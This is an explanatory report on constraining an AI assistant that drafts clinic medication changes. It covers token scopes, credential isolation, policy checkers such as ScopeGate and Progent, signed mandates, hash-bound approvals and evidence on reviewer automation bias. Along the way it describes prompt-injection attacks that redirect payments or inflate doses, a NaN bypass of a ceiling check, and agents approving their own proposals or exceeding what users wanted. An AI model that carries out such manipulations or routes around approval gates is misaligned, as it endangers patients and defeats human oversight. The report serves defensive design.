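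A SMART server grants access through a token, a temporary key that carries the approved scopes. The clinic can make the token expire when the physician closes the chart, or after a few minutes. The standard recommends that tokens last five minutes for software that runs without a user present. But such software uses `system/` scopes, which aren't tied to one patient, so an assistant that prepares proposals overnight needs a gateway in front of the record server to limit each job to a single chart.

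The assistant should never hold the key needed to change the medication list. Credential confinement means keeping that key in a separate component that the AI system cannot use directly. In the clinic, a small program called the write service holds the key and posts a dose only after confirming the physician's approval. The write service's access can also be limited. For example, `system/MedicationRequest.ru` lets it read and update medication orders but not delete them.

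This protects the list only if the assistant cannot get the key. An assistant that can run commands on the same computer as the write service might find the key in a configuration file, so the service should run on a separate machine or under a separate, isolated account. The record server should also refuse changes to medication orders from the assistant's identity. With both measures in place, someone who takes over the assistant completely can still only submit drafts. A summary of health-sector guidance by Imprivata (2026) similarly recommends that AI propose medication changes rather than execute them.

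### Checking the values in each call

Scopes are too coarse to control a dose. They distinguish types of record and operations, but a FHIR update normally replaces an entire order, so permission to update the dose is also permission to change the drug. Tool permissions have the same problem. If the assistant may call `create_dose_draft`, the program around it will typically check only that the patient field contains text and the dose field contains a number, so it would accept another patient's identifier or a wrong dose such as 200.

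In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of common agent software: LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a fixed check on the actual values in each call that would refuse the call before it took effect if anything was wrong.

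LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none of them checks the values the model supplies. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model names and run it with those values. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the types of action and the permissions of the API key, but within those limits it forwards any amount and customer the model supplies.

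Developers can add the missing check themselves, and LangChain lets them add a human approval step. The audit is therefore evidence about what developers get without extra work, not about every product built with these tools. It covered particular versions of the code and didn't include Stripe's remote servers. Shah and Kathrotia cite it as a sign that default settings lag behind the research, but they didn't repeat the audit.

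In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a scripted request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried it out on a simulated payment system. Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, blocked the same request because the account wasn't on the merchant's approved list.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and let ten legitimate test cases through. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that was given the reason for each failure. Because one person designed both ScopeGate and the attacks, these results are weak evidence of how well it would stop a determined outsider.

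An early version of ScopeGate had a bug that a clinic could easily repeat. It refused any amount above a ceiling, but the test "greater than the ceiling" is always false for NaN ("not a number"), a special value in computer arithmetic, so a payment of NaN dollars passed. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling. A clinic with a 40 mg ceiling for lisinopril proposals should likewise accept a dose d only when 0 < d ≤ 40, rather than refuse it when d > 40.

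ScopeGate also refuses a call if the check crashes, which engineers call failing closed. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) instead let the call proceed, so that a fault in the checker doesn't block legitimate work. That may suit an experiment on how many tasks agents complete, but on a medication list it would let changes through unchecked whenever the checker failed.

The choice of model affects how often these checks are needed. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that cheaper models attempted the attacker's action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for flagship models. A clinic may not know whether its vendor uses a cheaper model or a flagship one.

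### Progent and the question of who writes the rules

Someone has to decide which values are acceptable for each task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy checker that sits between an agent and its tools and compares every call with a list of rules. A rule for the lisinopril case, in a simplified form of Progent's notation, might be:

```
allow create_dose_draft when
  patient == "P-107" and order == "MR-552"
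  and dose_mg in [10, 20, 40]
```

Progent applies any "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules, and it blocks a call that matches neither. The agent normally receives an error message that gives the reason, so it can try a different approach. The check doesn't use a language model, and the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no call that the old ones didn't. For example, removing 40 from the list of doses wouldn't need approval, but adding 80 or a second patient would.

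Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted malicious instructions. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. They configured the approver to accept every request for wider access, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial AgentDojo rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. These experiments mostly used GPT-4o, now an old model, and included no medical records.

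Mellafe Zuvic would object to part of this design because no part of a policy should, on that view, come from a model's output, even indirectly. Whatever misleads the model could also corrupt the rules. Progent's solver partly answers this objection. It prevents a misled model from quietly widening the rules, but it can't detect whether the first set was already too wide. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 critique, also warns that the guarantees are only as good as the rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

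For regulated records, Mellafe Zuvic has the better argument about values that could hurt someone, such as a dose or a patient identifier. Progent supports fixed rules that override the ones a model writes. The clinic could set the dose ceiling in those fixed rules and take the patient's identifier from the open chart, so that the model decides only which reading tools each task needs.

Even perfect rules would not block every manipulated call. If hidden text causes the assistant to propose 40 mg instead of 20 mg, the call still satisfies the rule above, and the physician receives it as an ordinary draft.

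### Mandato's signed permissions

Rules inside a program are hard for an inspector to find, and harder to trace to the person who authorised them. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes putting these rules in a mandate, a digitally signed document modelled on the civil-law contract by which one person acts for another. The mandate identifies who grants the authority and which agent receives it. It also lists the permitted tools, the limits on their values, any conditions such as time of day, the expiry date, and whether the agent may pass its authority on.

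Each permission also specifies whether a call runs automatically, waits for a person to confirm it, or is forbidden. The clinic's medical director might sign a one-month mandate that lets the assistant read blood-pressure data automatically, requires confirmation for dose changes, and forbids deleting orders. If the assistant handed part of the job to another agent, it could pass on no more authority than it had, and it couldn't let an action that needed confirmation run automatically.

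A proxy enforces the mandate. The agent connects to the proxy as though the proxy were the tool server, and the real servers accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. The proxy refuses a call if the mandate has expired, if it can't verify the signature, or if its list of withdrawn mandates is too old.

No test results support any of this yet. Racioppi's August 2026 paper describes a system still under construction and sets targets to measure later. These include logging every call and, for nearly all automatic decisions, adding a delay of no more than 5% of a typical tool's running time. Racioppi also leaves open whether the law would treat a signed mandate as a true delegation of authority.

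### What narrow access costs

Narrow permissions can block information the assistant needs. If a home blood-pressure reading carries the wrong category, the filter will hide it, and the assistant may propose a dose from incomplete data. The clinic should make the assistant report missing information rather than work around it, and should test the permissions on real workflows before relying on them. More precise rules can reduce these problems. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a cruder defence that removed whole tools before each task. The cruder defence led to fewer completed tasks and let more attacks through.

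Requests for wider access can also pile up. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval. But if a clinic handled 200 patients a day with five rule changes each, that rate would produce 60 requests a day, on top of the drafts. When staff keep approving the same harmless request, such as access to one more type of laboratory result, the clinic should add it to the standing permissions. It shouldn't add write access just because the requests are a nuisance.

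Older record systems are the hardest to fit into this scheme, because some offer only a single key that opens everything. In Okta's *Survey*, software buyers ranked excessive access as their second-highest security concern about AI agents, and Okta recommends replacing "all-or-nothing" keys with permissions for particular tasks and resources. A clinic often can't make that change without its software supplier, but it can put a program called a broker in front of the old system. The broker holds the powerful key and offers the assistant only a few narrow functions. Imprivata sells a product of this kind, which it says can also cut off an agent's access in real time.

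A flaw in a broker could expose the whole system. The broker also needs an interface it can control. If the only way into an old system is through its screens, an agent has to click buttons as a person would, and Progent can't check those clicks because it handles only text-based tool calls. In that case, it may be safest for the assistant to work from a read-only copy of the chart and for the physician to type in the 20 mg by hand.

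## Building the approval step

The write service holds the key to the medication list, so it needs a reliable way to tell whether the physician has approved a change. A field that reads "approved: yes" won't do, because it doesn't show which dose the physician saw, and any program that can edit the field can set it. A safer sequence has seven steps:

1. The assistant proposes a change.
2. The clinic's software freezes the proposed entry and the evidence for it, and computes a fingerprint of each.
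3. An eligible approver sees the exact change beside the current entry.
4. The approver accepts, edits or rejects it.
5. The software stores an approval record.
6. The write service checks the record and makes the change.
7. The write service reads the entry back from the system of record.

The assistant takes part only in the first step.

### Freezing the proposal

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a text or file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the input is one line or an entire chart. The same input always produces the same hash, and changing even one character produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a SHA-256 hash can identify the exact content an approver saw.

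The clinic's frozen entry contains a proposed change to order MR-552 for patient P-107, from lisinopril 10 mg once daily (version 3) to 20 mg once daily. The entry's hash, shortened here, is `7c1e…a94d`. If a bug or an attacker later changed 20 mg to 80 mg, the hash would no longer match.

A hash is computed from an entry's exact characters, so "20 mg" and "20.0 mg" have different hashes even though they mean the same dose. The software therefore has to put every entry into one fixed format before hashing it. The hash must also cover the whole entry. If it left out the frequency, someone could change "once daily" to "twice daily" without invalidating the approval.

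The software also saves a fixed copy of the evidence, here the blood-pressure readings and the latest kidney and potassium results, because the material behind a link can change after the approver has read it. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposed set of rules for organisations that switch between AI providers, has a similar rule for purchase orders. If an order links to an attachment that could change, the system must either lock the attachment's content or check it again before sending the order.

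### What the approver sees

The physician should see the old and new doses, 10 mg and 20 mg, side by side, with the evidence below. *Approval-Gated Integration Writes*, Amigo's documentation for a product whose agents handle patients' messages, recommends showing reviewers both the old and new values. It also recommends marking any field that the agent inferred from a conversation.

The software should build this screen from the frozen entry, not from the assistant's description of it. An assistant misled by hidden text could describe a jump to 80 mg as a routine refill. Banks have the same problem with malware that alters a payment after the customer enters it. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, calls the remedy "What You See Is What You Sign". European payment law has a similar rule for online payments. According to the FIDO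 Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020), the payer must see the amount and payee, and the authorisation applies only to those.

The button's wording also matters. In Amigo's product, approving a refill request sends it to the pharmacy queue but doesn't certify that the refill is medically appropriate, and the company tells customers to make this clear on their screens. The clinic's physician is also making the medical decision, so the button could read "Change dose to 20 mg".

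If the physician does nothing, the clinic should treat that as a refusal. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, tells hospital inspectors not to accept automatic authentication of entries that a practitioner cannot review. Under the same guidance, as reproduced in *A 0454*, failing to disapprove an entry within a set time does not count as authenticating it. Software can easily enforce this. For example, Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow*, a template for developers, automatically rejects a request if nobody decides within 24 hours.

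### The approval record

Suppose the physician accepts 20 mg at 14:06. The software stores a record like this:

```
approval         AP-2207
patient, order   P-107, MR-552
replaces         version 3 (10 mg once daily)
approved entry   20 mg once daily   hash 7c1e…a94d
evidence         3 files            hash e05b…31f8
rules            dose policy, version 12
approver         D-14, physician
decision         accept, 14:06
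valid until      14:36, one use
```

The write service then runs a series of checks, and refuses to write if any of them fails or can't finish.

| Check | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The entry has the approved hash | The physician accepts 20 mg and the system saves 80 mg |
| Nobody has used this approval before | A repeated request creates a second order |
| The approval has not expired | A network fault delays the change for a week, during which the patient's blood pressure falls |
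| The approver still has the required role | A physician who has lost prescribing rights changes a dose |
| The approver is a person, not the AI system | The assistant approves its own proposal |
| The entry is still at version 3 | The change overwrites a colleague's |

The write service should mark the approval as used before it sends anything. If it waited until afterwards, two copies of the program could both find the approval unused and both act on it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, EffectMatch, that marks approvals as used first and keeps them marked even if the program crashes before finishing. The physician may then have to approve the same change again, but a crash can't produce a second dose change.

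The system should check the approver's role at the time of writing, because a person's authority can change after they approve. Majid likewise separates approval from sending and requires a fresh check of authority just before the system sends anything. In the clinic, the write service would look up D-14 in the current staff directory rather than rely on the word "physician" in the record.

The assistant's account should lack permission to create approval records, because telling the assistant not to approve its own changes is not enough. Zhang and colleagues argue that if an agent could supply the approved outcome, or report the actual one, the check would amount to the agent vouching for itself. Even without that permission, an assistant that can control the physician's browser could press "accept" in a session where the physician has already logged in. OWASP advises banks to use a different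 method for authorising a payment than for logging in. A clinic could similarly require the physician to touch a physical security key for each dose change.

### When a colleague gets there first

At 14:04, a colleague hears that the patient has been dizzy and lowers the dose from 10 mg to 5 mg. The medication list is now at version 4, but the physician's screen still shows version 3 when the physician accepts 20 mg at 14:06. The approval is genuine and its hash matches, but the physician agreed to replace a 10 mg dose, not a 5 mg one.

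The FHIR standard lets the write service send its update with the condition `If-Match: W/"3"`, which means "only if the entry is still at version 3". If the version doesn't match, the server refuses the update with the error "412 Precondition Failed", according to Google Cloud's *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags*. The server should make this comparison itself, because if the write service read the version and then sent the update, a colleague could save a change in between.

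When such an error occurs, the write service should cancel the approval and return the case to the physician, who can now see the colleague's change. Programmers often fetch the latest version and try again, but that would be dangerous here because the second attempt would replace 5 mg with 20 mg, a change the physician didn't approve.

Some systems have not required this check. In *Managing resource contention when sugge*, dennispatterson (2018) noted that updates suggested through CDS Hooks, a standard that lets decision-support tools suggest changes inside a health record, carried no equivalent of `If-Match`. Someone else could therefore change the record before a clinician accepted the suggestion. By contrast, the NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API* requires version checks for updates to Spine, the health service's central system in England.

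Version checks also miss relevant changes outside the record being updated. Suppose the laboratory reports a dangerously high potassium level at 14:05. The report is stored as a new laboratory result and the medication order stays at version 3, so `If-Match` would still allow the dose increase. Zhang and colleagues use the similar example of a company that approves a payment and then blocks the supplier. The write service should therefore also check for new results of the kinds the physician relied on. The clinic has to choose those kinds carefully, because if every new home blood-pressure reading cancelled an approval, the physician might never be able to complete a change.

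### When the physician edits the dose to 15 mg

Suppose the list is still at version 3, but the physician thinks 20 mg is too large a step and changes the proposal to 15 mg. Editing is a standard option in some agent software. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that LangChain lets a user approve, edit or reject an action.

An edit creates a new entry, and the approval must cover that entry alone. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, recommend storing three hashes:

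| | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 20 mg once daily | `7c1e…a94d` |
| Edit | Dose changes from 20 mg to 15 mg | `40b9…c2e6` |
| Approved entry | 15 mg once daily | `d83a…0f71` |

The write service will accept only `d83a…0f71`, so a program that still holds the 20 mg version can't post it. The record also keeps both the assistant's proposal of 20 mg and the physician's choice of 15 mg.

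The software should apply the edit mechanically, because the assistant might change something else if it rewrote the order. Even a mechanical edit can leave an entry that contradicts itself. For example, the dose field might read 15 mg while the instructions still specify one 20 mg tablet. Lisinopril tablets don't normally come in a 15 mg strength, so the instructions would need to specify a 10 mg tablet and a 5 mg one. The physician should see the finished entry before accepting it.

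The physician isn't bound by the assistant's list of permitted doses, but the write service should still apply the 40 mg ceiling to the edited dose, because people mistype numbers too.

If the physician rejects the proposal outright, the software should store the rejection and the reason. Amigo's product passes the reason back to the agent. The clinic could also block the assistant from proposing the same entry again on the same evidence, so that it can't keep resubmitting the entry until someone approves it.

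### Reading the result back

A server can report success even when it has saved something different from what it received. According to NHS guidance on appointment booking, the receiving system may merge new content with old, alter it under its own business rules, or not support every value. After posting the dose, the write service should fetch the entry and compare its drug, dose, frequency and patient with the approved ones. It can't just compare hashes, because the server adds its own version number and timestamp.

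Reading back one entry misses changes elsewhere. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an approved update marks an invoice as paid, but a trigger (code that runs automatically when data changes) also creates a notification that nobody approved. The invoice itself looks correct. In the clinic, saving a new dose might automatically send a prescription to the pharmacy.

EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, collects every effect within a defined part of the system, and cancels the whole operation if the effects differ from what the application approved. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 206 public business tasks, it allowed every correct operation and stopped every incorrect one. This method needs close control of the database, which a clinic may not have if it reaches its records only through a vendor's interface. Such a clinic can still find out in advance what each write triggers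 and show it on the approval screen.

### Why a log entry is not a permission

Bindschaedler and colleagues object to a simpler system that would just add the line "physician approved" to a log and continue, because a log records past events and doesn't authorise the next one. The line doesn't identify which content, rules version or workflow route the approval covered, so a program about to act has nothing to check its action against.

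They trace the problem to a change in who holds the credentials. Their main example is a reviewer who approves a change to a program's code before someone merges it into the main version. In the past, the reviewer typically also held the login that performed the merge. Now a coding agent may hold it while the reviewer reads the code elsewhere, so the agent can merge the change without waiting for approval.

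*Guarded Commits* proposes keeping each decision in a ledger to which programs can add entries but whose existing entries they can't alter. A separate component holds the only key for the final action, as the clinic's write service does. It acts only if four conditions hold:

1. The workflow went through the right kind of approval on the route it actually took. If the clinic sent refills to nurses and dose increases to physicians, a nurse's approval would not cover the change to 20 mg.
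2. The approver decided under the version of the rules, and the state of the ledger, that the system fixed at the start of the transaction.
3. The content matches the hash in the approval, including any edit.
4. If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, the system has checked that the approval or rule applies here and has stored a new record of the decision.

Bindschaedler and colleagues found no agent tool, rule checker or workflow engine that met all four of their conditions without extra work. GitHub, for example, can tie an approval to a particular state of the code, but not to a frozen copy of the evidence or a version of the rules. The conditions leave a gap for medical records because none requires checking that the current entry is still the version the reviewer saw. A clinic that adopted the design would still need `If-Match` for that check.

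#### If the write or the log fails

The component acts only if the ledger contains a valid approval record. If it stores the record but the external system then fails, it tries again with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system detect a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. If the external action succeeds but the ledger has no record of it, the workflow blocks further actions on the same target or requests a new review. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can prevent duplicates only if the receiving system handles the keys properly.

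Majid is more cautious about retries. A lost reply doesn't prove that an action failed, so in Majid's design the system sends each approved action at most once. If the reply is lost, the system records the outcome as unknown and holds back conflicting work until it has evidence of what happened. The design has no implementation or measurements yet.

Retrying an update to the medication list is fairly safe. If the first attempt succeeded, the entry is already at version 4, so the server will refuse a second update meant for version 3. The write service can then read version 4 to check whether it contains the service's change. A prescription sent to a pharmacy may have no such protection, so Majid's rule suits it better.

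TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026) documents a defect in an AI extension for TYPO3, a system for managing websites. When the extension failed to save an approval, it logged a warning and ran the approved action anyway. An agent could therefore delete something with a person's approval and leave no record of who had given it. One of the extension's two approval interfaces also didn't check whether the waiting actions were the ones it had displayed.

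The August 2026 fix requires each decision to include the hash of the actions the person reviewed. The extension now doesn't run a write if it can't save the approval. It still accepts a rejection that it can't save, because blocking the rejection would leave the unwanted action pending, and someone else could then approve it.

#### What Bindschaedler and colleagues tested

The first test covered the component that checks the route through a workflow. It used 999 artificial workflow plans, some correct and others with one of three faults: a missing approval step, the wrong kind of approval, or an approval that covered only some routes. The checker accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one. The same people designed the plans, the faults and the checker, so this result shows that the program implements the rule but doesn't show that an attacker couldn't get around it.

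They then applied the design to 271,035 records of past human decisions on code changes written by AI agents, machine translations of Wikipedia articles, and suggestions from an AI writing assistant. The software reproduced the stored hash of the finished content in all 252,386 records that included it.

The more useful results concern how many reviews a system could skip under two settings. The first reused an earlier decision when the new case matched it exactly on certain features. The second also applied automatic rules, which let through short translations that passed some basic checks and code changes that affected only documentation. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared each skipped review with the human reviewer's decision.

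| Workload | Records | Reviews skipped by reuse alone | Disagreement, share of all records | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreement, share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The low disagreement percentages can mislead because they include all the cases that people still reviewed. When reuse and rules were combined, the decisions differed in about 1% of skipped reviews for code changes, 42% for translations and 38% for writing suggestions. No automatic rule applied to the writing suggestions, so adding rules did not change their figures.

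The translation rule did especially badly. It raised the share of skipped reviews by 8.21 percentage points and overall disagreement by 5.20 points, so the reviewer had made a different decision in about 63% of the extra cases it skipped (5.20 / 8.21).

Disagreement here means that a person edited a translation the rule would have published unchanged. Some of those edits may have been matters of taste. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched 25,004 disagreements for common patterns and could classify only 13.8% of them. In most of those, people had smoothed awkward sentences or moved phrases around. The rule checked a translation's length, structure and glossary terms, and none of those checks could detect an awkward sentence.

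A clinic could make the same mistake by skipping review for small dose increases whenever the drug, units and range were valid. Those checks would catch a dose of 200 mg, but they wouldn't show that the patient had recently started fainting.

The study didn't include a live system or compare the design with existing approval software. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so Bindschaedler and colleagues invented some to test that part of the program. They didn't test whether an agent could steal the key or get around the component that held it. None of the data came from medical records, and agreement with a past reviewer doesn't show that either decision was right. The percentages are best read as a reason for caution about skipping reviews, not as an estimate of hospital results.

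### Reusing an earlier approval

*Guarded Commits* allows an earlier approval to be reused only if the rules are the same version, the new case matches the old one on every feature that matters, and the earlier reviewer's credentials meet the current requirement. Each reuse creates a new record that must point back to an original decision by a person or an authorised rule, not to another reused approval.

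The hard part of reusing an earlier decision is choosing which features must match. For translations, the match used the original passage, the language pair and the version of the rules, but not the surrounding article. Even when all three matched exactly, the reused decision differed from the reviewer's in about a third of cases.

For a dose change, the features would include the patient's other drugs, symptoms, kidney function and recent blood pressure. Two cases would almost never match on all of these, so reuse would save little work on the medication list. If cases often did match, the clinic would probably have left out a relevant feature. Reuse might work better for reminders to order the same blood test after the same kind of dose change.

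### Approving one write, a batch or a whole category

"Approved" means different things in different software products. Majid compared the public documentation of several. In DeepSeek Harness, which runs AI agents, an approval covers a single tool call. In OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, it can cover a category of commands for the rest of a session. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, an automatic policy can grant permission without any person involved.

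| Approach | What one decision covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Per item | One exact write | Many requests, and reviewers who stop reading them closely |
| Batch | Several writes that the approver sees together | One wrong write can pass among several correct ones |
| Tiered | One write or a category, depending on the risk | A wrongly classified write can skip review |

Amigo's product seeks approval for each protected write separately. When its agent attempts one, the software stores the exact tool name and values and waits for a person to decide. The agent can use that decision once, on its next turn. If the waiting write has expired by then, the agent reports that it didn't complete the action. Each conversation can have only one write waiting, so a second can't replace the one a reviewer is looking at.

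Amigo's approval step is off by default. The agent writes without approval until the customer requires it, either for all writes or for both reads and writes. Amigo recommends requiring approval for medication writes unless the customer's policy has cleared a low-risk case, such as adding a request to a queue.

With TYPO3's extension, the approver makes one decision on the whole batch of actions an agent proposes in a turn. The hash ensures that the batch doesn't change after review, but the approver can't accept two actions and refuse a third. A small batch can make sense when the writes depend on each other, such as the lisinopril list change and the matching prescription, but a single approval for ten unrelated patients' doses would be harder to justify.

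AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends tiered approval, because sending every action to a person leads to careless approvals. An agent can read data freely, a low-risk write needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. If nobody responds in time, the system should send the request to someone else or default to a safe option, usually blocking the action.

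The tier assigned to each write determines whether a person sees it. AWS therefore advises against relying on a language model to assign tiers if it has read the same untrusted material as the agent, since hidden text could cause it to mark a request as low-risk. Fixed rules should determine the final classification. In the clinic, any change to a dose would go to the physician, even if the assistant classified it as minor.

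AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies tiers to food benefits. In its sample policy, an agent may approve a routine renewal if the household's income hasn't changed and the model's confidence score is at least 0.92. A second rule sends every case with a change of income to a caseworker, even if another rule would let the agent approve it. The second rule works only if changes of income are detected reliably. If the agent supplies both the income finding and the confidence score, it could misread a payslip and approve a renewal that should have gone to a caseworker.

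AWS also allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a type of operation once and the agent repeats it without asking again. Each approval should cover a specific command, set of values or resource, and someone must be able to revoke it. AWS rules out approvals for every future operation of a given type because they remove human oversight of those operations.

AWS's sample code shows how easily an approval can become too broad. In one example, reposted in HKU SPACE's *Human-in-the-loop constructs for agentic workflows in healthcare and life sciences*, an agent needs a supervisor's approval to discharge a patient from hospital. The code stores the answer as a single "approved" flag for the session, without the patient's identifier, so after one approval the agent could discharge a second patient in the same session without asking again. Another of the examples prevents this by including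 the patient's identifier in its approval key.

A standing approval in the clinic could let the assistant create a blood-test reminder one to two weeks after a dose change, for one physician's patients, until the end of the month. An approval for "all changes to lisinopril" would be shorter to write, but it would let the assistant raise a dose without a physician reviewing the increase.

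## How well human reviewers catch errors

The approval gate can confirm that the physician accepted 20 mg, but it protects the patient only if the physician would have noticed a wrong dose. Automation bias, or undue trust in the machine, can affect reviewers from the first draft they see. Approval fatigue develops more slowly, as reviewers who face many requests pay less attention to each. Researchers usually measure either effect by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

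### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest of these experiments comes from software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026 the company made an automatic check the default for many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, although a rejected plan may be unwanted rather than dangerous.

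For the experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The automatic classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

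The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. Fewer prompts let its agent work longer without supervision, and Anthropic advertises in the same post that business customers using the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. An earlier version of the classifier did worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions where Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

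Approval prompts in coding tools may be a poor guide to clinical or legal review. They interrupt other work, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and often show only a bare command. A physician who reviews a dose is making a medical decision about a known patient, and an officer who signs a police report may have been at the scene. Both put their names to the result. Clinicians also don't accept AI text automatically. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two live pilots in which staff used 12% and 20% of AI-drafted replies to patients.

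But clinical errors can be harder to spot than the planted commands, which were obviously dangerous. For example, 20 mg of lisinopril is an ordinary dose that is wrong only for some patients.

### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* is closer to the clinic's situation. According to a summary, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Each one was missed by at least 13 of the 20. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

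The two-thirds figure is a rough estimate because the study included 20 physicians from one hospital system and only four errors. The study was also a simulation, and replying to a patient is a different task from changing a dose.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which an AI tool listened to real appointments and drafted 7,545 notes for 31 physicians over two months in 2024. The physicians evaluated 356 of the notes and reported omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. These figures include only the errors that physicians noticed when asked to look, so the number they missed is unknown. The participants were volunteers who judged notes from their own visits, and most evaluated fewer than the 20 notes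 requested.

In the same pilot, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) exactly as the AI wrote them. Some may have signed without reading, but the lack of edits doesn't prove it. Physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they evaluated, so some unedited notes may have needed no changes.

Other studies are more encouraging. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists who worked with the model usually identified this content, and together they produced fewer errors overall. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in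 physicians' notes that they had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, although the notes would look the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot.

The tasks may explain part of the difference. A specialist examining one difficult case has more reason to question the software than a family doctor clearing a queue of messages.

### Experience and wrong advice

Automation bias in medicine predates chatbots. In a mammography experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Sánchez (2026), who reviews the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats findings from simulated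 reading experiments as a signal that needs confirmation, not as a demonstrated effect in practice.

Later studies had similar findings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases and found that more training strongly protected them, though the sample was small. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. It adds that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. For example, a physician who has to open three screens to find the latest potassium result is more likely to accept the assistant's answer without checking it.

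### Missing facts and false statements

O'Kane and colleagues think omissions may be particularly difficult to spot because, unlike a false statement, a missing fact leaves no sentence to question. If the assistant leaves out the patient's report of fainting, the proposal for 20 mg still reads well.

The evidence on human reviewers is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, although that comparison is based on very few errors.

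AI checkers have a much clearer weakness, which is catching omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight designs of AI judge the transcript of a consultation and notes that each contained one error. They measured how often the judges scored a correct version of the note above the flawed one, which guessing would achieve half the time. The judges did so 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50–63% when it was an omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

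### How many errors get through

A clinic can estimate the effect of review with one line of arithmetic:

```
errors entering the record =
    drafts × error rate × (1 − share caught)
```

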